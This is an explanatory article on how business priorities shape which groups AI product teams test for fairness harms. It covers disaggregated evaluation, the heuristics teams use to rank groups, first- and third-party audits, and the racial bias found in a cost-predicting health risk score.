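# How business priorities shape which fairness problems AI teams assess

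## What a fairness assessment is and who chooses its subject

A fairness assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an attempt to find out whether the system treats some groups of people worse than others, and how. The system might score loan applications, turn speech into text, suggest the next word of an email or unlock an office door for faces it recognises. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), which describes a free software library for this kind of work, calls the problem to look for a fairness-related harm. This is a harm that a system does to people as members of a group, such as a race, a gender or people with a disability.

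A fairness assessment can't cover every harm to every group, so someone has to decide which harms to look for, in which groups, and how to measure them. That person is usually an AI specialist or a regulator, and seldom someone the system affects.

### Three kinds of harm

An allocation harm arises when a system helps to hand out opportunities or resources and one group unfairly gets less. For example, a bank's scoring program might reject creditworthy women more often than equally creditworthy men. A quality-of-service harm arises when a product works less well for some people. If a voice assistant keeps mishearing a regional accent, its owner doesn't lose a job or a loan, but gets frustrated and eventually stops using it. Representation harms concern how a system portrays a group or leaves it out. A phone keyboard that suggests "he" after "the doctor said" and "she" after "the nurse said"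 does this in a small way, many times a day. The representation harms in *AI Fairness Checklist* (Madaio et al.), a list of prompts for product teams, include stereotypes, insults and treating a group as if it did not exist. The paper also notes that one system can do several kinds of harm, and that individually mild harms can add up to a heavy burden.

The categories of harm overlap. Speech recognition errors caused by someone's accent are a nuisance when they use a voice assistant in the kitchen, but the same errors in an automated job interview may keep them from getting the job.

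Researchers have built more measures for some of the three kinds than for others. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI systems' ethical qualities from 257 computing papers and sorted them by the main harm each one indicates. Allocation accounted for 25.0%, representation for 13.1% and quality of service for 6.7%. The rest concerned matters such as privacy, users' understanding and energy use. These shares are rough, because the same statistic can be used for allocation or for quality of service, and the sorting followed each paper's own framing. Even so, a team looking for an existing measure will find more for allocation problems, such as lost loans, than for representation problems, such as stereotypes.

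### What an average conceals

Developers commonly test a system by computing one performance figure for all users. Suppose a system has 10,000 users, with 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. If the error rate is 4% for group A and 20% for group B, the system makes 360 errors for group A and 200 for group B, an overall rate of 5.6%. A manager who sees only the overall rate cannot tell that group B's error rate is five times group A's. Disaggregated evaluation solves this problem by measuring performance separately for each group.

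The overall error rate is a weighted average, 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%. Cutting group A's rate by one percentage point removes 90 errors and lowers the overall rate to 4.7%. To get the same improvement from group B, the team would have to cut that group's rate by nine points, from 20% to 11%. If managers judge the team on the overall rate, it gets the same credit for either change, and it may well find the first one easier.

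In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the extreme example of a system that is right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in another, yet still scores 90% for accuracy. They compare disaggregated evaluation to American drug regulation, which requires separate reporting of trial results by race, gender and age. They also note that the method finds differences in performance, so it doesn't cover stereotyped or demeaning output. The keyboard described above could predict men's and women's typing equally well and still assign the professions by sex.

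### Six choices that shape the result

Barocas and colleagues set out eleven choices that go into such an evaluation, from its goal to how much of it to publish. Six decisions matter most for whose harm comes to light: the use case, the performance measure, the stakeholders, the groups, the data and the threshold for action. Barocas and colleagues do not treat the threshold as a separate step, but Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) cover it in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, where they asked product teams to settle how they would determine whether their system was behaving fairly. A face-recognition lock on a workplace door, one of Barocas and colleagues' examples, can illustrate all six decisions.

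The use case affects which failures an assessment can find. A face-recognition lock that works well on evenly lit photographs may work badly in a dim lobby. The software must also detect a face before it can identify whose it is, so evaluators who use only pictures in which detection succeeded will miss the people whose faces it failed to detect.

The lock can wrongly open to a stranger, which may lose the employer property, or wrongly stay shut to an employee, who then cannot get to work and may feel singled out. The team's choice of performance measure determines which error it counts. A team that reports only the first measures the employer's risk and leaves out the employee's. A team can also overlook stakeholders without noticing. If it thinks only of office staff, it will not test the lock on the night cleaners.

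Comparing men with women, and then darker skin with lighter, can miss errors that fall mainly on women with darker skin, so evaluators need to look at combinations of groups. They also need to know who belongs to which group. Asking people is more respectful than guessing, but it may not be possible. Guessing from a photograph can lead to mistakes and cause offence. Some people would rather not appear in such a dataset, whatever its benefits.

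Data can hide a gap because of what it contains or because there is too little of it. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, but a collection of well-lit portraits will not show this. A random sample of 1,000 users from the example above would contain about 100 members of group B. Their measured error rate of 20% would have a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, compared with just over one point for group A. For a group with ten members in the sample, the measured rate would be nearly worthless, so small groups can be left out of an evaluation without anyone deciding to exclude them.

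The last element is the threshold, the size of gap at which the team will act. Rismani and colleagues found that only 26.9% of the measures in their collection came with an explicit criterion, and few of those came with a discussion of where to set it. A common rule of thumb accepts a system if the disadvantaged group receives favourable decisions at no less than 0.8 times the rate of the other group. If everyone in the example is qualified and every error is a wrongful refusal, 96% of group A and 80% of group B are accepted. The ratio is 0.83, so the system passes, even though group B is refused five times as often as group A (20% against 4%). Barocas and colleagues cite a related warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that readers grow indifferent to differences between numbers close to 100%.

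A performance gap between groups does not by itself show that a model is unfair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that a model that performs as well as it can for every group will generally not perform equally well for all of them, because the groups' data differ. A higher error rate for one group may come from neglect or from cases that are harder to predict. Finding out which takes further work, and equal error rates are not always the right target.

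### Customers, users and the people judged

When a bank buys credit-scoring software, the bank is the customer, and the loan officer who reads the score is a user. The applicant has neither bought nor used the software but has the most at stake. Madaio and colleagues use the term direct stakeholder for anyone who uses a system or is directly affected by someone else's use of it, by choice or not. The loan officer and the applicant are both direct stakeholders. A customer may also be one. For example, a person who pays for a dictation app and dictates into it is a customer, a user and a direct stakeholder.

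When the buyer of the software is not the person it evaluates, the software company's income depends on someone who doesn't bear the full harm of its errors. A bank's interests partly overlap with a loan applicant's, since the bank loses business when it wrongly refuses a borrower. But the bank loses one loan among thousands, while the applicant may lose a house. A performance measure that suits the bank can give that refusal little weight.

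Some evidence suggests that people assessed by AI systems would choose different fairness tests. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) invited 18 people without AI training to design their own tests for a credit-rating model based on 1,000 German records. In individual sessions of about 95 minutes, they produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied a standard measure unchanged, but only two of those concerned a legally protected characteristic. The others looked at features such as having an unskilled job. One participant wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, whereas credit-rating specialists typically single out the young. Eighteen criteria dealt with which facts the model may use, not with outcomes.

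The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through a university's own channels. They had explained the standard measures and the legally protected characteristics beforehand, which should have drawn participants towards the conventional choices, yet most chose differently. That alone does not make their choices better. One participant asked why a lender should collect gender at all, but a lender that stopped collecting it could no longer check its error rates by gender.

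### What developers and outsiders can see

First-party evaluation is testing by a system's own developer, and third-party evaluation is testing by outsiders such as academics, journalists or consultants. One difference is access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes three levels: black-box (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box (seeing some of the system's internals) and white-box (seeing all of them). Developers have full access, while outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

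A development team also knows its system's components and intended uses, and it can test before release. Outsiders mostly test later, when the harm may already have happened, and they cannot test a system whose outputs never become public, such as a score that circulates only inside a company. But their results are more credible, and they may have knowledge the developers lack. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out that outside researchers and ordinary users often meet behaviour that never appears in controlled tests, and conclude that no single party sees everything.

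White-box access, which lets auditors see a model's internals, may matter less for measuring a fairness gap than the dispute over it suggests. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying gaps between two groups, then trained auditing programs to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. More queries and larger auditing programs improved the estimates more than access to the internals did. However, the classifiers had only five input features and used synthetic data, and the auditing programs were given the two groups to compare. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that an outsider with enough queries can measure a gap once someone has thought to look for it.

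Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued with general-purpose AI models and 248 later sources, 211 of them wholly third-party. They scored how much detail each gave on seven topics, including bias, unequal performance and privacy, on a scale from 0 to 3. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The comparison somewhat favours third parties, because the researchers searched for third-party evaluations of these topics but counted developers' reports even if they contained none. The scores also exclude tests that companies run but don't publish.

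Only the developer can provide some facts, such as who labelled the training data and under what conditions. Outsiders are also selective, focusing mostly on prominent American and Chinese models. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

### Missing a harm and compounding it

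Even a company with good intentions and a generous budget has to assess some groups before others, because there are too many to test at once. Five age bands, three gender categories and six ethnic groups make 90 combinations. Ten languages raise that to 900, and testing each for three kinds of harm takes 2,700 tests for a single product. At 100 people per combination and language, the company would have to recruit 90,000 participants and ask each of them about personal characteristics. Since every company has to rank groups, the question is whether its ranking is defensible.

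That also requires knowing what determines which problems teams assess, and when their choice makes an inequity worse rather than only failing to detect it.

Barocas and colleagues argue for testing disadvantaged groups partly because of the danger of compounding existing injustices, but they do not define "compounding". Madaio and colleagues, after working with ten product teams, concluded that teams' priorities may compound existing inequities despite good intentions. Strictly, compounding means widening a disadvantage that a group already had. Suppose group B in the example is a marginalised group, with less power, wealth or recognition. If the team never tests group B and changes nothing, it misses a harm, but the error rates stay at 4% for group A and 20% for group B, and the gap remains 16 points. If the team repairs the system for group A alone and lowers that group's error rate to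 2%, the gap grows to 18 points, even though the service group B gets is no worse than before.

The result of a fairness assessment can depend on the measure used. If group A's error rate falls from 4% to 2% and group B's from 20% to 12%, the difference shrinks from 16 points to 10, but the ratio rises from five to six. The result can also depend on which disadvantage the team tracks. A lender whose gap in error rates between two groups stays constant may still widen the wealth gap between them every year by refusing creditworthy borrowers in the poorer group.

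A claim that a disadvantage is compounding therefore requires naming the disadvantage and measuring it at two or more points in time. A single evaluation can show that a gap exists, but not whether it is growing. Repeated measurements are hard to find. Rismani and colleagues found only a few papers in their collection that discussed using their measures for long-term monitoring, all of them on energy use and emissions.

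## How ten product teams decided whom to test

Madaio and colleagues asked people who build AI products to plan a fairness assessment of their own system, and recorded how they argued over whom to include. The 33 participants were product managers, engineers, data scientists and designers on ten teams at three unnamed technology companies. Their products included a tool that picks out skills from CVs, a chatbot, programs that summarise documents and meetings, and a fraud detector for money transfers.

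### Three hours of planning

Each team's product manager first gave a 30- to 60-minute interview about how the team worked and what it had already done about fairness. Seven teams then completed two 90-minute video workshops, held two to six weeks apart. Some teams sent two people to the workshops and one sent seven. The other three teams, which made a text predictor, a speech-to-text service and a security product, did only the interview.

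The researchers adapted the workshops from the list of choices by Barocas and colleagues. Each team had to decide what good performance meant for its product and how to measure it, which uses and places to consider, which people to focus on, what data it would need, and how to tell whether the system was behaving fairly. To choose which people to focus on, participants first named the direct stakeholders for whom the product was most likely to perform poorly, then the demographic factors that mattered for them, then the groups within each factor. A team that chose age might settle on the groups under 18, 18 to 65 and over 65.

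The researchers encouraged the teams to keep planning between the two workshops. None did, though some had other fairness work under way. The teams had only a few weeks and had products to ship, so this is weak evidence of indifference. But it means all the planning in the study took place in about three hours, with a researcher leading the call.

The researchers recruited volunteers through direct emails and message boards about AI fairness, and asked them to bring colleagues. These volunteers probably care more about fairness than the average developer does. That makes their difficulties more significant, since a less interested team might never get far enough to run into those difficulties.

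### The fraud detector and its customer

Some teams easily chose a measure because their field had a standard one. Speech-to-text developers, for example, use the share of words their system gets wrong. Most teams had no such standard and spent much of the workshops discussing what counted as good performance.

One text prediction team usually judged its product by how often users accepted its suggestions. Its members doubted that acceptance rates would reveal unfairness. If speakers of one dialect accept 20% of suggestions and everyone else accepts 30%, the suggestions may be worse for that dialect, or its speakers may prefer to type their own words. The team had invented measures of output quality and of how catastrophic the failures were, and it wanted to use them. On other teams that had invented measures, members could not agree whether to use the new ones or the old ones. *Practitioner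 Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews, also concludes that teams need to agree with their stakeholders on what fairness means for a given product.

The fraud detection team had already faced a quarrel over which measure to use. The system's stakeholders were the companies that ran the money-transfer platforms, the local government auditors who checked the platforms' transactions, and the people whose transfers might be wrongly flagged. According to an engineer on the team, the side responsible for catching fraud wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side wanted a more flexible one that would not label nearly every client a fraudster. The dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team made both sides meet, and they reached an agreement that let the work continue, though the tension remained.

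That agreement was about overall performance. When the researchers asked how the team would measure fairness, the two participants could not choose a metric without consulting the same stakeholders again. The technical manager did not think the choice was the team's to make, because "the customer defines what is the best metric". The customer here was the platform company, and the people wrongly flagged had taken no part in the negotiation.

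Madaio and colleagues present the dispute as a case of a team putting its customers ahead of the people its system judges. The example is slightly awkward because the engineer said the team "gave in to the commercial point of view", and the commercial side wanted fewer flags. The platform's honest clients wanted that too, but their interests and the platform's differ over who gets the remaining flags.

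Suppose, using invented figures, that the platform handles 100,000 honest transfers, 90,000 from group A and 10,000 from group B. A strict model wrongly flags 6% of group A's transfers and 10% of group B's, or 6,400 in all. A looser model wrongly flags 1% and 8%, or 1,700 in all. Switching to the looser model removes nearly three-quarters of the false alarms, but group B's rate barely falls. Its members were less than twice as likely as group A's to have a transfer flagged, and now they are eight times as likely. A customer who watches only the total will not notice the change. The study doesn't report how the real system's errors fell across groups, and nobody in the negotiation had a reason to ask.

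### Stand-ins for the people affected

Participants knew they lacked outside knowledge. A product manager on the text prediction team wanted to hear from experts on harms to non-binary people or from people who had experienced those harms, and wanted the same for speakers of under-represented dialects. Another manager, on the text summarisation team, said designers' decisions about a dialect should agree with a native speaker's view. But the teams usually dealt only with customers and users, and many consulted users only for feedback on something already built, which was too late to influence what the team chose to test.

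Some participants suggested drawing on the experiences and identities of their own team members instead. The text prediction team's manager recognized that the problems a team finds this way depend on who is on it, so they may not match the harms people actually experience. The researchers think hiring people from a wider range of backgrounds would help but doubt it would be enough, because a company can ignore or fire the people it hires for their different perspectives.

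Launch schedules made it harder to consult the people affected, since consultation is slow and has to start again in each place. The text summarisation manager described pressure to release in every language and country at once, with "the gas pedal" pressed "to the metal", and friction over anything that slowed this down. Madaio and colleagues argue that a company should engage with the people affected before it enters a new place, and give this as much weight as technical feasibility.

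Teams that knew which groups to test still needed data on who belonged to each group, and company privacy rules restrict that data. A member of the CV team said the company had no approved way to collect it. The rules protect users from leaks and misuse, but they also kept teams from checking whether their products served those users equally well.

Barocas and colleagues describe four ways to get a test dataset. A team can reuse an existing one, which is cheap, but the dataset may contain too few people from small groups and often isn't labelled by group. It can gather material from the web, where consent is doubtful. It can use records from the system's own operation, which reflect its real users but may not be labelled by group either. Or it can collect data from people specifically for the test. Each option was difficult for the teams. Because of agreements with customers, some would have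 had to change their data-sharing policies or rebuild part of their infrastructure. Others had never collected demographic data. A technical manager on the summarisation team said they took whatever data they could get.

Members of three teams had asked, or were considering asking, fellow employees to volunteer demographic details, in one case linked to some of their messages. Participants saw problems with this too. One said the data would come from "people who type like us, talk like us", and the meeting summarisation team's data would be mostly in English, although its product served speakers of many languages.

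An employee sample can still reveal a problem worth pursuing, such as a system that works worse for employees with a certain accent. But if the system works equally well for all employees, the team has learned little about customers who are older, poorer, less educated or on another continent, and may stop testing too early.

### Severity and numbers

Each team listed far more direct stakeholders than one evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked how it would choose among them. Participants debated this more than any other part of the workshops and reached little agreement. They proposed four kinds of prioritisation heuristic, or rule of thumb for deciding which groups or harms to assess first.

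Several teams wanted to start with the worst harms, but some had no way to measure severity and would have to rely on their own judgement. An applied scientist on the text prediction team suggested multiplying perceived severity by the estimated share of users in the affected group. A product manager on the meeting summarisation team asked how to weigh a severe problem for a few users against a milder one for many.

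A dictation app might slightly mishear 1,000,000 users with a common regional accent, which the team rates at severity 1, and fail 20,000 users with a speech impairment much more badly, which it rates at severity 20. Multiplying users by severity gives 1,000,000 points for the accent and 400,000 for the impairment. The team would look at the accent first, even though it rates the harm to each user with the impairment as 20 times as severe.

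The first group is 50 times the size of the second, so the second would rank higher only if its harm were more than 50 times as severe. Rating severity from 1 to 5 would rule this out, because the worst harm would count only five times as much as the mildest. A group less than a fifth the size of another could then never rank above it, however badly the product harmed its members.

The rule still has some merit. If the severity ratings are right and the team can fix only one problem, fixing the accent problem removes more harm in total. Each person with the accent matters as much as anyone else. A team that ignored how many people a problem affects would have to put one badly served user ahead of a million served almost as badly. Written ratings are also easier for a colleague to dispute than a hunch.

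The scientist's proposal to multiply was close to ordinary risk management. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises companies in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) to rank risks by severity and likelihood. Severity covers how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. According to the OECD's glossary, the European Union's AI Act and the American government's risk framework both define risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity.

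Madaio and colleagues object to the rule on two grounds. First, AI systems affect people in many ways that are hard to measure, so a single severity score gives a false impression of precision. Second, weighting by group size puts larger groups ahead of smaller ones that may be more marginalised. The first objection would apply to almost any ranking, including one made by instinct. The second is more damaging. Developers disaggregate results in a fairness assessment because the largest group dominates an overall average. If they then choose which groups to examine by multiplying severity by size, they reintroduce that weighting at an earlier stage, and may exclude a small group before anyone has computed its error rate.

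The team counts current users, which makes the worst-served groups look smaller than they are, because people tend to stop using a product that serves them badly. The score also doesn't account for repeated harm, though the same applied scientist said the team should consider the accumulated harm to a group.

*AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks the kinds of harm that AI incidents cause without using severity figures. It needs only an order of stakeholder groups, from least to most severely affected. This avoids pretending that one harm is exactly 20 times as bad as another, but someone still has to choose the order. The paper's order places "subjects" below businesses and investors, and vulnerable groups below the general public. The paper also checks whether its results hold under other orders, which a team with a single column of scores would not normally do.

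The OECD guidance doesn't tell companies to multiply anything, and it adds some safeguards that the workshop rule lacked. Companies should discuss the ranking with the people affected, explain it publicly, and move on to lesser harms once they have dealt with the most significant ones. The users with a speech impairment would have to wait while the team worked down the list, and the team would never test the app for them if the budget ran out after the first item.

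### What is easy to test or repair

The second heuristic was to start with groups that the team already had data on or was working with, or whose problem looked easy to fix. A manager on the CV team gave top priority to people who dictate their CVs, because the team already had contact with its company's accessibility group. The text prediction team's manager mentioned support for British English, which the team could improve quickly. Members of three of the seven workshop teams talked about choosing groups whose problems were easy to fix.

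Madaio and colleagues answer that British English speakers are unlikely to get especially poor service, and that neither AI systems nor society typically marginalises them. The manager who raised the example struggled with this point later in the workshop.

With a small budget, though, choosing the groups that are easiest to test can make sense. A team that can fix five modest problems in the time it would take to start on one hard problem may do more good with the five, and it gets practice in running an evaluation. But groups are easy to test largely because of where the company has already spent money. It has plenty of data on people who use its product heavily, and staff who know the language varieties it decided to support years ago. Past spending can also help a disadvantaged group. The CV team could easily reach disabled users because of an earlier decision to work with them. Similarly,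 a company that recruits speakers of a neglected dialect this year will find them easier to test next year.

### Headlines

Some participants thought about what would happen if a failure became public. They imagined it as a newspaper headline, or recalled scandals at other companies, such as Amazon's CV-screening system, which became a standard example of bias. A developer on the chatbot team wanted to catch offensive replies before a user could post one and it went viral. A product manager on another text prediction team said the biggest risk was that people would associate the brand with unequal performance.

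This rule favors people who can attract attention on social media, and it can lead teams to assess harm to the company instead of harm to users. It is also backward-looking, because teams learn which failures make news from products that have already failed.

Some kinds of harm are also easier to publicize than others. A user can screenshot an offensive reply from a chatbot, but no single user sees that a system's error rate is 20% for one group and 4% for another. If a fraud detector holds up someone's transfer, that person can't tell whether the system treats other people differently. Teams that use the headline test will therefore tend to think of insults and stereotypes before unequal service, even where the unequal service does more damage.

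Still, concern about bad publicity sometimes leads a team towards a marginalised group. When the text prediction team discussed British English, the applied scientist asked how much bad publicity poor service for its speakers would cause, then ranked African-American speakers higher on both severity of harm and likely publicity. This concern could move the team from the easy choice towards people with a stronger claim because others had already made racial bias in American technology a public issue, so it would not help a group without such advocates.

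### Customers and markets

The last heuristic was to put the needs of customers and markets first. The fraud team's engineer said that if an organisation talks only about business performance, the project will favour the groups that matter most to the business. A technical manager on a team that built a text-clustering tool said business stakeholders treated fairness as good to have. Participants on almost every team also said that products reached new places in the order set by market tiers, a company's ranking of countries or languages by business opportunity.

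Customers can tell a team how a product behaves in daily use, and their money pays for the staff who would run the assessment. Some buyers will ask about bias because they would be held responsible for it. The text prediction team's design manager wasn't against listening to customers, but worried about which ones the company heard from. If 99% of them were white men in corporate America, asking what features they wanted would leave everyone else out.

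Madaio and colleagues explain the participants' priorities with a distinction from management research. A company may involve stakeholders because this helps its performance or profits, or because it is right to involve them. Often a company has both reasons to talk to the same people. But the first reason hardly applies to someone like the wrongly flagged client, who has a great deal at stake but whose departure would cost the company very little. The researchers interpret many of the participants' priorities as following the first reason.

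### From a ranking to a wider gap

The researchers conclude that all four heuristics "may compound existing inequities", though the heading of that part of their paper omits the "may". Showing that inequities compound would require error rates from two different dates, and the study contains no error rates. Its evidence is what people said while planning an evaluation that they might never run.

A rule proposed in a workshop could widen the gap only if the team adopted it, and the paper doesn't report that any team settled on one. The team would then have to run the test, find a problem and fix it in a way that helped people who were already well served more than those who were not.

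The text prediction team's rule for choosing whom to test could widen or narrow the gap between groups. Suppose the team's product makes errors on 5% of suggestions for most American users, 7% for British users and 15% for speakers of African-American English (again, the numbers are invented). If the team chooses by ease and lowers the British rate to 5%, the gap between speakers of African-American English and British users grows from 8 points to 10, while the gap with other Americans stays at 10. If it chooses by likely publicity and lowers the rate for speakers of African-American English to 10%, their gap with other Americans is cut in half. The same people proposed both rules in the same workshop, so business pressure could have led to either result.

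Participants' accounts of the fraud dispute, market tiers, missing budgets and privacy rules are better evidence than their comments on ranking, because the former describe a past event and existing practice. These accounts are first-hand, but nobody outside the study can check them against the anonymous companies' records, and the account of the dispute comes from two people on one team. Participants discussed ranking in response to a researcher's question. Business reasons clearly came readily to them, but the workshops couldn't show how often those reasons decide the matter.

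The range of products was also narrow. Six of the seven workshop teams made language technology, where unfairness often means a poorer service, and only a few of the products related to decisions about people's jobs or money. A team whose software approves loans might reason differently, particularly if a regulator could ask for its results. The researchers submitted their paper in July 2021, so the workshops took place before general-purpose chatbots came into wide use. Madaio and colleagues call for larger studies, research that follows teams over time, and studies of companies that require their staff to carry out fairness evaluations.

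### A list from above

Many participants wanted someone else to make at least some of these choices. The applied scientist on the text prediction team said the list of demographic factors was almost infinite, and wanted the company's linguists and researchers to draw up a list that every team had to consider. Each team would then decide which factors mattered for its own product. A colleague complained that teams kept duplicating each other's work. The participant from the CV team proposed a central store of test data that any team in the company could use.

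Central guidance would save teams work and set a minimum for those with no enthusiast for fairness testing. But Madaio and colleagues, several of whom worked at Microsoft Research, are wary of it. They suspect that some participants wanted guidance so that they would not be responsible for choosing whom to test. A list of groups written at headquarters might also reflect the company's commercial priorities, or its writers might assume that the same groups matter in every country.

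Microsoft (2022) later published a requirement roughly like this in its *Responsible AI Standard*. Teams must identify and prioritise the groups at risk of poorer service, "including marginalized groups", according to how and where customers will use the product. They must consider characteristics both singly and in combination, set targets for the lowest acceptable performance and the largest acceptable gap between groups, and tell customers about gaps that remain. The study's companies are anonymous, so it is unclear whether the requirement met these participants' wishes. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an internal tool that brings the standard's requirements together, so the standard was still in use three years later.

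A companion guide from Microsoft (2022) counts anyone whom a system evaluates as a direct stakeholder, whether or not they chose it. Under that definition, the fraud team would have had to list wrongly flagged clients as stakeholders. The guide also requires teams to prioritise groups and explain how the fairness concern applies, but it gives no rule for the order. A team could comply by multiplying severity by group size, or by starting with the easiest group. The requirement lets reviewers see the choice, which has some value, but it doesn't rule out any of the four heuristics.

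### Paying for the first test

Listing whom to test costs little compared with running the tests. Participants needed money for data, labelling and staff time, and the text summarisation team had no budget for extra testing. A technical manager on a team that dropped out after the interview asked how anyone could prioritise a fairness evaluation when it did nothing for market share.

Several teams said that managers wanted evidence that a system treated groups unequally before they would fund a disaggregated evaluation, but the teams needed the evaluation to get that evidence. The CV team knew of harms its product might cause, and its member felt able to tell executives what could go wrong. But the team had neither a measured gap between groups nor a success story from another team that had found and fixed one.

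The circle is harder to break when the gap between groups is small. By a standard statistical calculation, a test with about 75 people from each group has a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap between the 4% and 20% error rates in the earlier example. To have the same chance of detecting a gap between 4% and 6%, the team would need about 1,900 people from each group. A team might manage the first test in an afternoon with volunteers and take the result to its vice-president. It could not do the same for the smaller gap, even though two extra errors in every hundred would add up to a great many across millions of users.

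Evidence can also come from outside the company, through a journalist's investigation, an academic test or a run of complaints. The team then gets a budget to test the group that the outsiders chose to examine. If no outsider has studied a group and the company has no data on it, that group has to wait until a manager is willing to pay for a test without knowing what the result will be.

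## A health risk score judged by the buyer's measure

Outsiders supplied evidence of this kind about a risk score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Yet the score accurately predicted how much each patient would cost, which is what its developer had built it to do. The buyer's interest had determined what counted as good performance, as it had for the fraud detection team whose customer chose the metric.

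The paper doesn't name the product, but New York's financial and health regulators identified it as Impact Pro, from the insurance group UnitedHealth, in a letter that Government Technology reported. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

### Why buyers wanted a cost prediction

The extra care, called high-risk care management, gives patients dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. It is expensive, so places are limited. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the doctor received some background information and decided whether the programme would help.

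The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. That spending was its prediction target, the quantity an algorithm learns to predict from past records.

Cost was a convenient target because sicker people cost more on average and insurers record what they spend on everyone. No dataset has a variable called "future health needs", as Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*. Cost also suited the buyers, because the programme was partly meant to save money and the patients with the highest future costs seemed to offer the largest savings.

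Commercial pressure is only part of the explanation. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar algorithms, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used ones by how well they predicted cost.

### Why cost understates need

But people can need care without getting it. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. When they held the specific illnesses constant, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

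Everyone in the study had insurance, so being uninsured can't explain the gap. The researchers point to earlier work on other causes, such as poor transport, work and childcare demands that leave no time for appointments, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or White doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

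Comparing average spending would not have revealed the shortfall in spending on Black patients, which appears only when they are compared with equally ill White patients. The average Black patient in the study cost more than the average White patient, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because Black patients had more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20).

### One score, two results

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital spends $8,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $6,400 on Black patients. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $32,000, so an algorithm that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score. An auditor would have to count their illnesses, not just compare their costs, to find that the Black patient is sicker. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $32,000, it admits a White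 patient with four conditions but not a Black patient with four, whose predicted cost is $25,600.

Both auditors test for calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group. In symbols, E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White], where R is the score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. The formula doesn't specify Y, so someone has to choose it. If one group gets less spending at every level of illness, a score generally can't be calibrated for both cost and illness.

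Obermeyer and colleagues ran both tests on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015. The score passed the test that used cost as the outcome. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059, respectively.

The score failed when the outcome was illness. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions doesn't show how severe they are, so the researchers also compared blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Black patients did worse on all five at the same score. Based on earlier clinical research, the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

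A third check, of representation, would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so a team that looked only at these shares might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate what the Black share of patients above the cut-off would be without the gap in health. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

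Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the 46.5% share as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The simulation does use such a measure, but it relies on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance. The simulation shows the size of the problem, but changing the algorithm's target would not by itself raise the share to 46.5%.

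### Changing the target

In a separate test, the researchers trained three algorithms in the same way on the same patients, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table shows the patients each algorithm ranked in roughly the top 3%, including their share of the whole test group's costs and illness. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Prediction target | Black share of top group | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions |
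|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share. The choice of target was therefore a choice about fairness, though most of the people making it would have seen it as a technical detail. This choice also comes before any fairness assessment, and Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit that begins after an institution has set the objective may certify an unequal policy.

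After finishing their study, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Unlike the product teams that could not collect demographic details, the developer evidently had the data to find this out earlier but no reason to look.

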